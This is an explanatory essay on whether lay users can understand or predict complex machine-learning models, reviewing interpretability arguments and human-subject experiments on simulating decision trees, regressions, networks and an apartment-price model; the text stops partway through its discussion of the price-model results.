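# Whether lay users can understand complex AI models

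## The claim that interpretability requires simplicity

Machine-learning models are programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than following instructions written by a programmer. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model in terms a human can understand. The definition does not specify which human, and an engineer may understand a model that means nothing to a lay user. A lay user is someone with no training in machine learning who uses a model or is affected by its decisions, such as a loan applicant or a person scrolling through a social media feed. Many researchers hold that a model must be simple before people can understand it. Others reply that people can predict what a very large model will do without following its calculations.

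Imagine a bank whose loan model has three rules. It refuses anyone who missed more than two payments in the past year, approves anyone else who earns over £40,000, and approves the rest only if their debts are less than a fifth of their income. Applicants can apply these rules to themselves in a few seconds. A neural network that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, then uses repeated rounds of multiplication and addition to produce an answer. If that took five million multiplications, a person doing one a second without sleep would need about 58 days per photograph. Yet the same person could glance at the photograph and nearly always predict whether a good network would answer "cat" or "dog".

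A model's features are the pieces of information it uses. The loan model has three (missed payments, income and debts), while the network has one for every number in the photograph. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that are set by training. If the bank fitted its rules to past loans, the numbers in those rules (two payments, £40,000 and a fifth) are parameters. The weights that the network multiplies by are also parameters, and it has millions of them, while the largest models have trillions of parameters.

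A clear model is one whose inner workings the user can see. With a black box, the user sees only the inputs and outputs. The distinction depends on access, regardless of the model's size. The loan model becomes a black box as soon as the bank keeps its rules secret. Publishing every weight of the cat-and-dog network would make it a clear model, but wouldn't help anyone much. Writers in the field often conflate access with size. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, the Alan Turing Institute's guide for the public sector, applies "black box" to any system whose workings are opaque or inaccessible to human understanding.

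### The argument, premise by premise

The case for simplicity runs like this:

1. To understand a model is to hold the whole of it in mind and work out, from an input, what it will output.
2. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and can get through only so many steps in a reasonable time.
3. A large model has far more parts and steps than that.

So people can understand only small models.

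The first premise follows Lipton (2016), who offers it in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* as the strictest sense of model transparency, though he has doubts about where it leads. For the second, Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, cite a 1956 psychological finding that people can keep about seven objects, give or take two, in working memory. They add that this limit is flexible, because with repeated exposure people bind several pieces of information into one familiar chunk, which they can recall as a unit. What counts as one object therefore depends on what the person already knows.

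Leslie illustrates the limit with the regression y = a + bx, in which one feature x predicts one output y, and b gives the change in y for each unit of x. Anyone who remembers straight-line graphs can use it. Leslie then adds features until there are ten thousand, each with its own weight. The formula still uses only multiplication and addition, but nobody can keep track of what each part contributes to the result. Leslie writes that the complexity of black-box models, which often have millions of parameters, "ranges well beyond the limits of human-scale cognition and understanding". The guide therefore tells public bodies to use standard, readable techniques where they can. It also concedes that the most effective methods for classifying images or recognising speech will probably be opaque. If the argument is right, some useful models cannot be understood by the people who use them.

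People might be able to understand a large model through a short post-hoc explanation, which is information produced after training to account for an output without changing the model. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, doubts that this scales. Too much information overwhelms users, so an explanation can only be so long, but models can keep growing. As parameters multiply, an explanation of fixed length has to leave out a larger share of what went into the output.

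Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states the same intuition as a theorem. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes f. An explanation is another function g with K(g) ≤ k, where k is the most complexity a person can manage. Let ε(k) be the smallest error, measured against f, that any such g can achieve. Rao proves that ε(k) > 0 whenever k < K(f). For worst-case error, this is because a g with zero error would match f on every input and so be the same function. K(g) would then equal K(f), which is greater than k, so g would be too complex to count as an explanation.

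The theorem is less damaging than it looks, because an error above zero may still be tiny. It classes an explanation as imperfect even if a user can predict the model correctly with it 99 times in 100. Rao also shows that an explanation covering only one region of the inputs can be much simpler than one covering them all. The larger problem is that Rao assumes, without evidence from human subjects, that the length of the shortest program corresponds to the mental resources that understanding requires. Program length does not depend on the choice of computer, except for a constant, which Rao treats as negligible for complex functions. But the constant can be as long as a routine built into the computer. A computer with a built-in routine for telling cats from dogs would need only a very short program to imitate the network, and people already have something like that routine.

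### Lipton's three levels of transparency

Lipton wrote his paper out of impatience with researchers who called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguishes three things they might mean by a transparent model.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable in the strict sense if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. A person could do this for the loan model but not for the cat-and-dog network.

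A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a medical decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A decomposable model can still be far too big to simulate. Lipton also warns against relying too heavily on this property. In a linear model that predicts flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who looked only at that weight could wrongly conclude that vaccination increases the risk of flu.

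Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. The guarantee matters to an engineer who has to retrain a model on new data, but hardly at all to a loan applicant. Lipton remarks that humans have none of these kinds of transparency.

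Simulatability can be judged by a model's total size or by the length of one calculation, and these can differ greatly. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. If a bank assesses applicants with a full tree ten questions deep, the tree contains 1,023 questions, but any one applicant answers only ten of them. A person could work through a single case by hand in a minute or so and still have no grasp of the tree as a whole. An ordinary neural network uses nearly every parameter in every calculation, so it fails on both measures. The argument for simplicity leaves the measure unspecified, but the choice matters to a lay user. Someone who wants to know why the bank refused them needs to follow only one path through the tree, while someone who wants to know whether the bank treats people fairly needs to understand much more of it.

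Lipton also denies that any family of models is interpretable by nature. He concedes that "reasonable time" is vague, but argues that human abilities are so limited that the vagueness covers only a few orders of magnitude. An unwieldy list of rules, a linear model with a huge number of features or a very deep tree could each be less transparent than a compact neural network. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model also often needs inputs that engineers have combined and transformed by hand, so its weights apply to quantities with no everyday meaning. If the argument for simplicity succeeds, it supports using small models with familiar features more strongly than it supports using decision trees in general.

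Sokol and Vogt go further and hold that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. They cite a 2022 experiment in which people who saw a drawing of an entire decision tree tended to pick the feature at the top as the most important, which it need not be. Lay readers may therefore misread even a small model. None of this refutes computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using simple models in high-stakes decisions, which rests largely on the risk that a post-hoc explanation misdescribes its model.

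### The counterclaim: matching behaviour is enough

Critics of the argument reject its first premise. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea of a mental model, a person's inner picture of how a system behaves, which the person uses to predict it. A mental model has to suit a task, but it doesn't have to describe the system's inner workings. The paper takes an example from the design writer Donald Norman, in which a refrigerator's owner can know what the controls do without knowing how the refrigeration cycle works. The owner does need to be able to answer what-if questions, such as whether turning the dial one way will make the milk colder. If the owner predicts this correctly, the mental model is adequate for that task, even if the owner's idea of what happens behind the panel is wrong.

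The same could hold for software. Suppose someone asks a large language model, a network trained on text, to sort social media posts into political and non-political ones. The network may use hundreds of billions of parameters, but a reader who has never heard of parameters can probably still predict how it will sort most posts, because the reader has a concept of politics too. Popowski and colleagues therefore distinguish what is complex for a computer to execute from what is complex for a person to understand. For most adults, "Is this about politics?" takes up a single chunk of working memory, regardless of how much computation the model needs to answer it.

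Sarkar is pessimistic about explanations, but one of his arguments supports the same side. People can know every part of a system and still be unable to predict it. For example, physicists have complete equations for three bodies moving under gravity but no general formula for where the bodies will be. Knowing the parts is not always necessary either, since engineers can model many aspects of a flowing liquid with equations that ignore its particles. By analogy, Sarkar concludes that a network's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining what it does.

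According to Lipton, the American credit scoring company FICO cites interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Borrowers have learned to raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which lowers their debt ratio. They can do this without understanding regression, as long as they know whether changing a feature raises or lowers the score.

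Proponents of the counterclaim acknowledge that not every large model is predictable. Popowski and colleagues report that people who face complex algorithms often rely on folk theories, which are informal and incomplete beliefs about what the system is doing, and that users commonly find social media feeds unpredictable. Concepts also vary from person to person, so one reader may consider a post political while another considers it a joke. The counterclaim is that size alone does not determine whether users can predict a model. Popowski and colleagues propose that this depends on whether the model follows a concept that is available to the user, compact, and aligned with the user's own version of it.

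The meaning of "simulatable" has loosened over time. In Lipton's strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can execute it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, require only that a person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, by any method, and they take success as a sign that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also uses the term for correct prediction, given an explanation. Under the strict definition, the argument for simplicity is almost true by definition, since nobody can execute a million steps by hand. Under the looser one, its conclusion is a prediction about human performance that experiments can test.

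### Kinds of prediction task

Experimenters have mostly used three tasks. In one, forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who set out the task in 2017, specify that the person must predict this output whether or not it is correct. For example, if the model classifies a cat as a dog, the right answer is "dog".

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts how changing the input would change the output. For example, an applicant whom the bank refused might ask what would have happened with £5,000 more income. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally framed the task as identifying what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. Hase and Bansal instead had people predict the output for an input that was already edited, because open-ended answers are hard to collect in bulk. The original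 version is harder, but closer to what the applicant wants to know.

In failure prediction, people judge only whether a model's answer will be right or wrong. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) showed people an image and a question about it and had them judge whether a network would answer correctly. An answer counted as correct if it matched at least three of ten human answers. A follow-up, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), paired this task with "knowledge prediction", a form of forward simulation in which people predicted the network's exact answer. When there are only two possible answers and the person knows the right one, the two tasks are equivalent. When there are more, someone may be sure that a network will miscount the giraffes in a photograph without knowing what number it will give.

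All three tasks also depend on how the experimenter handles explanations. Some explanations include the model's predicted probability for the case being tested, so people can read the answer instead of predicting it. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another.

### Three baselines

Suppose people predict a model's outputs correctly 80 per cent of the time. Whether that is impressive depends on the baseline, the score they would have reached without knowing anything about the model.

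The lowest baseline is blind guessing, which scores 50 per cent when there are two possible outputs and 10 per cent when there are ten. Naming the most common output every time usually does better. If the bank's model approves 80 per cent of applicants, a person who writes "approved" on every form scores 80 per cent, and one who studies the rules and scores 78 per cent has done worse. Failure prediction has the same problem, since always predicting success scores the same as the model's accuracy. *It Takes Two to Tango* dealt with this by using a set with as many failures as successes, where always predicting success scores 50 per cent. People who had never seen Vicki at work scored 54.24 per cent on that set, so they did know something about how such a network fails, but they beat the baseline by only about four points.

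The third baseline is the person's own answer. Suppose the cat-and-dog network is right on 95 per cent of photographs and a person is right on 98 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 93 per cent of photographs, because they agree whenever both are right (0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001). The person can reach that score by looking at the animals and ignoring the network. Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by balancing their test cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong. With two labels and an even split, someone who always names the true label scores 50 per cent, and only a person who knows something about the model's errors can do better.

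Balancing of this kind is the right way to test whether an explanation taught people anything about a model, but it is hard to reconcile with the counterclaim. On Popowski and colleagues' account, a reader who predicts the political-post sorter by asking "would I call this political?" is using an accurate mental model, and the network is predictable because it agrees with the reader. A balanced test removes that agreement as a confound. The same reader could score above 90 per cent on posts as they come and close to chance on a set in which half the cases are the network's mistakes. The first score is the better guide to how often the sorter will surprise its users, and the second to whether they can tell when it is about to go wrong.

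## Working out a model's output by hand

The most direct test of the argument for simplicity is to give people a whole model, with every number in it, and ask them to calculate its output. Slack, Friedler and colleagues did this in 2019, in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, with 1,000 people from Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research. Participants needed at least a high-school education but no mathematics beyond arithmetic, and they received $3.50 each. The task was close to simulatability in Lipton's strict sense, since participants had to do the calculation themselves.

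Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network in random order. The tree appeared as a flow chart, and the other two appeared as sheets of sums with blanks to fill in, with one sheet per layer for the network. The network was tiny; the researchers describe three nodes (intermediate sums) between its inputs and its output. They trained all the models on four artificial datasets whose features were letters standing for whole numbers, so participants could not use outside knowledge. Every type of model could classify the data perfectly, so a poor fit could not make a model seem hard to follow.

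For each model, participants first worked out whether the output for one input was "yes" or "no". Slack and colleagues then changed one feature slightly and asked for the new output, a form of counterfactual simulation. This time participants could see their earlier sums but had no blanks to guide them. Half the correct outputs were "yes", and the change altered the output half the time, so people could not score above 50 per cent by always giving the same answer or by repeating their first one. The researchers analysed the 930 participants who got a simple addition question right and said they had made a full effort. The table gives the number who answered correctly.

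| Model | First output | Output after the change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77.1%) | 719 (77.3%) | 594 (63.9%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (63.7%) | 579 (62.3%) | 425 (45.7%) |
| Neural network | 556 (59.8%) | 499 (53.7%) | 337 (36.2%) |
| Blind guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Running the tree only requires comparing two numbers, yet almost a quarter of participants got its first output wrong. Because guessers are right half the time, the share who could not run it must be larger. A rough correction is to assume that each participant either worked out both answers correctly or guessed both. If a share s of them could do the work, the share with both answers right would be s + (1 − s)/4. The last column of the table then implies that about 52 per cent of participants could run the tree, 28 per cent the logistic regression and 15 per cent the network. Even these figures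 may be too high, because someone who makes an arithmetic mistake can still answer a yes-or-no question correctly.

Slack and colleagues conclude that decision trees and logistic regression are interpretable in their sense and that neural networks are not, because people did no better than chance on the network's second task. The network came closer to passing than this suggests. The p-value, the probability of a score at least that far from 50 per cent if everyone were guessing, was about 0.03 before the researchers multiplied it by 28 to allow for the number of tests they considered, and 0.78 afterwards. On the first task, the difference between logistic regression and the network was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest this was because the two sets of sheets looked so alike.

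### One sheet of sums

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the paper, reproduces a logistic regression sheet. The sheet lists five inputs (a = −218, b = −220, c = 147, d = −9 and e = 34) and has instructions to multiply across and then add down. The weights below are invented to show how the calculation works.

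| Input | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|
| a = −218 | 0.01 | −2.18 |
| b = −220 | 0.02 | −4.40 |
| c = 147 | 0.04 | 5.88 |
| d = −9 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| e = 34 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| **Total** | | **0.25** |

The next steps on the sheet are to add 0.02, which makes 0.27, and to put this total into the formula 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)), which participants could type into Google. The result is about 0.57. Anything from 0.5 upwards counts as "yes", so the answer is "yes".

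If e drops from 34 to 20, its product falls from 0.68 to 0.40 and the final total falls from 0.27 to −0.01. The formula then gives a number just below 0.5, so the answer becomes "no". A participant who kept the first set of sums only had to correct one line. People seem to have taken such shortcuts. They spent much less time on the second task than on the first with all three models, and Friedler and colleagues infer that they were reasoning from their earlier work instead of running the model again.

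The shortcut is harder to use with a network. A changed input alters the sum at all three nodes, and each node outputs zero if its sum is negative, so a small change can switch a node on or off. That may be why the network was the only model on which people did noticeably worse after the change.

The sheet takes five multiplications and five additions, plus the formula. A network with the same five inputs and three intermediate nodes takes 18 multiplications, because each node has a weight for every input and the output has a weight for every node. In an ordinary network of this type, each weight adds one multiplication and roughly one addition, so a network with a million parameters needs about two million steps. At ten seconds a step, the sheet takes less than two minutes and the million-parameter network takes about 230 days without a break. Someone who makes one mistake in a thousand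 steps will complete the sheet's ten steps without error 99 times in 100, but will make about 2,000 mistakes in the million-parameter network.

### Counting operations

This comparison assumes that the number of steps determines how hard a model is to run by hand. To test that assumption, Friedler and colleagues used software to count every operation a model performed on a given input, including arithmetic, comparisons and value lookups. They then compared the counts with people's times and scores.

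One example is a decision tree with two features, a and b. The input a = −80, b = 200 reaches an answer after five questions, while the input a = −64, b = 115 needs ten. Each question takes three operations, in which the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached the end of the branch, and compares the value with a threshold to decide where to go next. Two more operations are needed to look up the final point and confirm that it is the end. The first input therefore takes 17 operations (5 × 3 + 2) and the second takes 32 (10 × 3 + 2).

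The count therefore measures the length of one calculation, not the size of the whole model. It varies with the input for a tree but is fixed for logistic regression and the network.

As the count rose, people took longer both to work out the first output and to say what the change would do, though Slack and colleagues note that on the second task the pattern was clearest for decision trees. Some spent more than 30 minutes on a single network, which is hard to call a "reasonable time", and the researchers suspect they kept going only because they feared losing their pay. Accuracy fell as the count rose for decision trees, on each task separately and on both together, but showed no clear trend for logistic regression or the network. The researchers had tried only a narrow range of counts for those two models, and some participants may not have understood the instructions, which could have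 hidden any effect of length.

Friedler and colleagues also report that people consistently failed to handle the largest networks in the study, and they suggest that trouble may begin at around 100 operations. They offer this figure cautiously because they did not test anyone on a tree or a logistic regression of that length, so the cause could be the number of operations or something about networks. A computer runs even the largest of these networks in far less than a second.

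An earlier survey also found that the length of the path matters. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) put 98 questions about decision trees to 69 people, including both novices and experts in data mining. They varied the number of end points in the tree, the number of branches at each question and how far down the tree a person had to look for the answer. The depth of the answer had the most influence on how well people coped, although researchers usually overlook it and judge a tree by its overall size. So a large tree can still be manageable for an applicant who wants to check a single refusal.

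### Which kinds of complexity cost the most

Operation counts treat all steps alike, but people may find some steps much harder than others. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues looked for these differences in decision sets, lists of rules that each match a condition to an output. The rules described the tastes or medical needs of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they knew about cooking or medicine. In an example from their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), one rule recommends dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm.

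The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied three things:

- the size of the set, from two to ten lines, with either two or five terms in each output
- the number of new concepts, from one to five, where a concept is a combination of conditions that can recur in several rules
- the number of times the features of the case in question appeared in the rules, from two to five.

They also compared two ways of presenting a concept. In one, a separate line defined and named the concept, and the rules then used that name. In the other, the rules spelled out the whole combination each time.

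Participants did three tasks with each kind of rule set. They worked out a recommendation, checked whether someone else's recommendation fitted the rules, and said whether a change to one observation would make that recommendation right or wrong. They were told to put accuracy first and speed second.

New concepts slowed people down the most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, in both the food and the medical versions. An extra line added only about one second, and an extra term in the outputs added about two. Repeating features had no reliable effect on time. The effect of size was statistically significant in only one version. Lage and colleagues say in their text that this was the food version, but their results table shows that it was the medical one.

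An extra line probably adds little effort because a reader can skim past rules that don't apply, much as they can ignore the branches of a decision tree that they aren't following. A new concept adds more because the reader has to work out whether it holds before using any rule that depends on it.

Naming the concepts slowed people down. They took about 13 seconds longer in the medical version, and eight in the food version, when a separate line defined each concept than when the rules spelled it out in full. The researchers had expected the opposite. But a name that someone has just read for the first time is one more thing to look up, because it isn't yet a familiar chunk in working memory. The delay seems likely to shrink as people get used to a concept, which the researchers suggest testing. If it does, a model built on concepts its users already know could be much easier to follow than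 one of the same length built on new ones.

None of the three kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The number of terms in an output came closest, with each extra term lowering the odds of a correct answer by a little over a tenth. The type of question mattered far more. In the experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high when people had to judge the effect of a change as when they had to work out a recommendation.

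This seems to conflict with the fall in accuracy that Friedler and colleagues found for trees. Lage and colleagues think the effect appeared in response times instead because of their instructions, since people who are told to put accuracy first will slow down before they start making mistakes. The choice of participants probably contributed too. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks, but analysed only 367. They excluded six people who had taken more than five minutes over a single question, and everyone who had failed the practice questions twice. They believe many people failed because the tasks were designed for experts. The results therefore describe the two-fifths of participants who could already handle logical rules, working on sets of at most ten lines. For lay users as a whole, the failure of more than half the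 recruits at the practice stage is at least as informative as the timings.

### When people rate larger models as easier

The evidence so far suggests that longer calculations are harder to carry out. Some researchers have instead asked people which models they find easier to understand or more convincing, and the answers don't always favour the smaller model. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) review this work in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed students pairs of models and asked which was more understandable. The students chose the larger models when the subject was employment, which they knew something about, and the smaller ones when it was prescribing contact lenses, which they knew little about.

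Allahyari and Lavesson's explanation is that the extra steps and features in a larger model can clarify a decision for someone who already knows what the features mean. This is plausible, but two subjects are weak evidence for it because they could differ in many other ways. Piltaver and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite conclusion, that people find more complex models less understandable. A reader who sees only one of these summaries will get a misleading picture of the study.

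The oldest case in the review is Kononenko's 1993 report that doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The doctors preferred a method that listed every feature of the patient with a weight for or against the diagnosis. A doctor who knows that a disease has a dozen signs has good reason to distrust a rule that includes only two, even if the rule is accurate and anybody could apply it.

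Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that the conflict arises partly because researchers use "interpretable" to mean different things. They call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and plausible if people are likely to accept it. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but implausible.

They then tested plausibility with 158 pairs of rules, each made up of a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. Online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada gave 1,002 judgments of which rule in a pair was more plausible. In one pair, both rules were for identifying edible mushrooms. The longer rule had four conditions (broad gills, a smooth stalk, one ring and brown spores), and the shorter one was based only on smell.

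The researchers measured how rule length related to preference with a correlation that runs from −1, if people always prefer the shorter rule, to 1, if they always prefer the longer. It was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, so people tended to prefer longer rules on both subjects. It was close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People did not reliably prefer shorter rules on any subject.

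Some of this preference came from misreading "and". People sometimes take it to add groups together, as in "she invited friends and colleagues", but in a rule it narrows the group to cases that meet both conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with other workers, who first had to pass test questions on the meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for rules about cities, and for rules about mushrooms it fell to 0.28 but remained significant. So at least some people who read a rule correctly still find a longer one more convincing.

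These ratings are a poor guide to whether people can predict a model's output. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not ask participants to apply a rule to a new case, and they deliberately chose subjects on which participants could not easily judge whether a rule was true. A long rule may be persuasive because it sounds thorough. The ratings are still evidence against using size as a general measure of interpretability, since people can find a shorter model less believable even when it is easier to work through by hand.

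### Routes that avoid the calculation

The experiments by Slack and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues are good evidence for two premises of the argument for simplicity, that people can work through only a limited number of steps and that large models have far more. Lay users made many mistakes even on models with a few dozen operations. The results are several years old, but newer models don't change how quickly people can multiply.

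Neither experiment tests the other premise, that understanding a model means working through it. Both teams gave participants the model and told them to use it, and both removed familiar meanings from the features so that participants had no other information to rely on. But in one of the datasets that Slack and colleagues used, the correct labels depended only on whether one particular number was negative. A network that had learned this rule perfectly would still take a page or more of sums to run by hand, but anyone who had watched it label 20 or 30 inputs might have spotted the pattern and predicted the next output at a glance. Participants couldn't do this because they saw only one input and one altered copy of it for each model.

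## Predicting a price model with its workings shown or hidden

Slack and colleagues made participants work through every sum. In ordinary life, people can use a formula more loosely, by glancing at the weights, remembering a few earlier outputs and guessing. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, revised 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured how good such guesses are. They ran four pre-registered experiments on Mechanical Turk, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data. The 3,800 participants, all in the United States, estimated the selling prices of apartments with help from a model.

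Each participant who was given a model saw one of four versions. The model used either two features or eight, and it was either clear, with every weight on the screen, or a black box. In the first two experiments, a fifth group priced the apartments without a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The two-feature model used only bathrooms and floor area.

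The researchers made the two models' prices match so that they could separate reactions to the presentation from reactions to the price. They gave both models the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, rounded every output to the nearest $100,000, and chose apartments for which the rounded outputs were the same. With one exception, described below, all participants who had a model saw the same predictions.

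The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those given a model first trained on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's price, gave their own estimate and then learned what the apartment had sold for. They then went through twelve new apartments, guessing the model's output for each (a task called forward simulation) before seeing the actual output and giving their own estimate of the selling price.

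### The formula and the extra bathrooms

The two-feature model is short enough to write on one line:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × floor area in square feet − $260,000

One of the test apartments had one bedroom, one bathroom and 925 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for the bathroom and $925,000 for the floor area, then subtracts $260,000, which gives $1,015,000. Participants saw this as $1.0 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000, so the formula's estimate was about 10 per cent too high.

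The formula adds $350,000 to any apartment's price for each bathroom. This works fairly well for ordinary apartments, probably because those with more bathrooms tend to be better in other ways too. To exploit this weakness, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or $1,516,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the price, but they add no space and leave less room for everything else. The apartment had no real selling price to compare, but the researchers were confident that $1.5 million was far too much.

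They also found a real apartment with a milder version of the problem. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula gives $1,190,000. Only for this apartment did the two models' rounded predictions differ, with the eight-feature model giving $1.1 million instead of $1.2 million. Participants saw both unusual apartments last, because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

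### How well people predicted the model

The researchers measured simulation error and deviation. Simulation error is the gap between the model's output and the participant's guess at that output. Deviation is the gap between the model's output and the participant's own estimate of the selling price, made after seeing the output. If a participant guesses that the model will output $900,000, sees that it outputs $1,000,000, and then estimates that the apartment sold for $850,000, the simulation error is $100,000 and the deviation is $150,000.

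The table shows averages from the first experiment. The simulation error and deviation columns cover the ten ordinary apartments. The last column shows participants' average price for the invented apartment, which the model priced at $1.5 million.

| Version of the model | Simulation error | Deviation | Price for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $1.48 million |
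| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $1.38 million |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $1.36 million |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $1.25 million |

People predicted the clear two-feature model best, as the researchers had expected. Showing the workings of the two-feature model cut the average simulation error by 36 per cent, but showing those of the eight-feature model raised it by 9 per cent.

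All four groups knew something about the model. Answering $1.2 million for every ordinary apartment would have missed the model's output by $390,000 on average, the lowest error possible with a single fixed answer. Even the group with the clear eight-feature model did much better than that. The black-box groups couldn't see the model's weights, so they must have relied on the training examples and their own sense of what makes an apartment expensive. A low simulation error therefore doesn't show that someone had worked out the formula. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes the same point about a different forward-simulation task, in which people could have learned to link a shape with a label without understanding the underlying rule.

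The evidence that showing the eight-feature model's workings did harm is weaker than the evidence that showing the two-feature model's workings helped. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not predicted the harm, and found it only when they went back to the data after their last experiment. They also compared the clear eight-feature group with the other three groups combined, including the one that did best. A fairer comparison is with the people who had the same eight-feature model as a black box. The reported tests imply that the $22,000 gap between these two groups was about twice its standard error, which is barely statistically significant.

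The second experiment makes the finding more credible. It repeated the first with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, in case New York's high prices had confused people. Average simulation error was $12,000 for the clear two-feature model, $20,000 for the two-feature black box, $22,000 for the eight-feature black box, and $26,000 for the clear eight-feature model. The order was the same as before, and the gap between the two eight-feature groups was larger relative to its standard error.

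Extra information may make people worse at this because they try to do the sum themselves. With two features, they can do it roughly in their head. With eight, someone who loses track may end up further from the model's prediction than someone who just compares the apartment with earlier ones. But the number of features may not be the only cause. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for total rooms, to allow for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake. Lipton's flu-risk weights are misleading in the same way when read one at a time. An eight-feature model in which every weight had the expected sign might have been easier to predict.

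### Following the model's advice

Having a model made participants' price estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying its price instead of adjusting it. The two-feature formula missed the real selling prices of the ten test apartments by about $178,000 on average. Participants with a model missed by $232,000 to $248,000, and those without one missed by $331,000.

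Participants stayed no closer to a clear two-feature model than to a black box with eight features, although the researchers had predicted they would. In the first experiment, their estimates differed from the model's by an average of $155,000 with the clear model and $151,000 with the black box, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of $50,000. Participants with the clear model did report more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment.

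The third experiment, with 1,000 new recruits, used a different measure, called weight of advice. Participants first priced all twelve apartments without knowing that they would later see a model. They then saw the model's price for each apartment and could revise their own. Weight of advice is the size of the revision divided by the distance between the participant's first price and the model's. If someone starts at $800,000, sees that the model's price is $1 million and moves to $900,000, the weight is 0.5. It averaged 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box, and the difference was again not significant. Another group saw the black box's outputs labeled "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely (0.61).

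Clarity may still affect how closely people follow a model. The 2018 version also compares both clear groups with both black-box groups, and the results conflict. In the first experiment, people with clear models stayed further from the model's price, while in the third they stayed closer and gave its advice more weight. All these differences were small but statistically significant. The direction of the effect may depend on how the task is set up, and these results don't suggest that clarity reliably makes people more willing to take good advice.

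Clarity might also affect people earlier, when they decide whether to use a model at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested this choice by having participants forecast hourly demand for rental bikes, with a bonus for accuracy. Some could only accept or reject the model's forecast, while others could adjust it by up to 50 bikes. The experiment also varied whether participants could see the model's logic. It mainly measured which option people chose and how well they then performed, so it concerns reliance on the model rather than the ability to predict its output.

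### Missing the large mistake

A good user of the price model would follow it on ordinary apartments and override it on the one with three bathrooms. Before the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected clear models to help users do this, because seeing that the model added $350,000 per bathroom would show them why its price for that apartment was absurd.

Instead, people with clear models stayed closer to the $1.5 million than people with black boxes did. Those with the clear two-feature model gave an average price of $1.48 million, so as a group they barely corrected it. People with the eight-feature black box gave an average of $1.25 million. The second experiment used lower prices and gave the same result. For the real apartment with two bathrooms, people with clear models made larger errors about the selling price than people with black boxes, and people with no model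 made the smallest.

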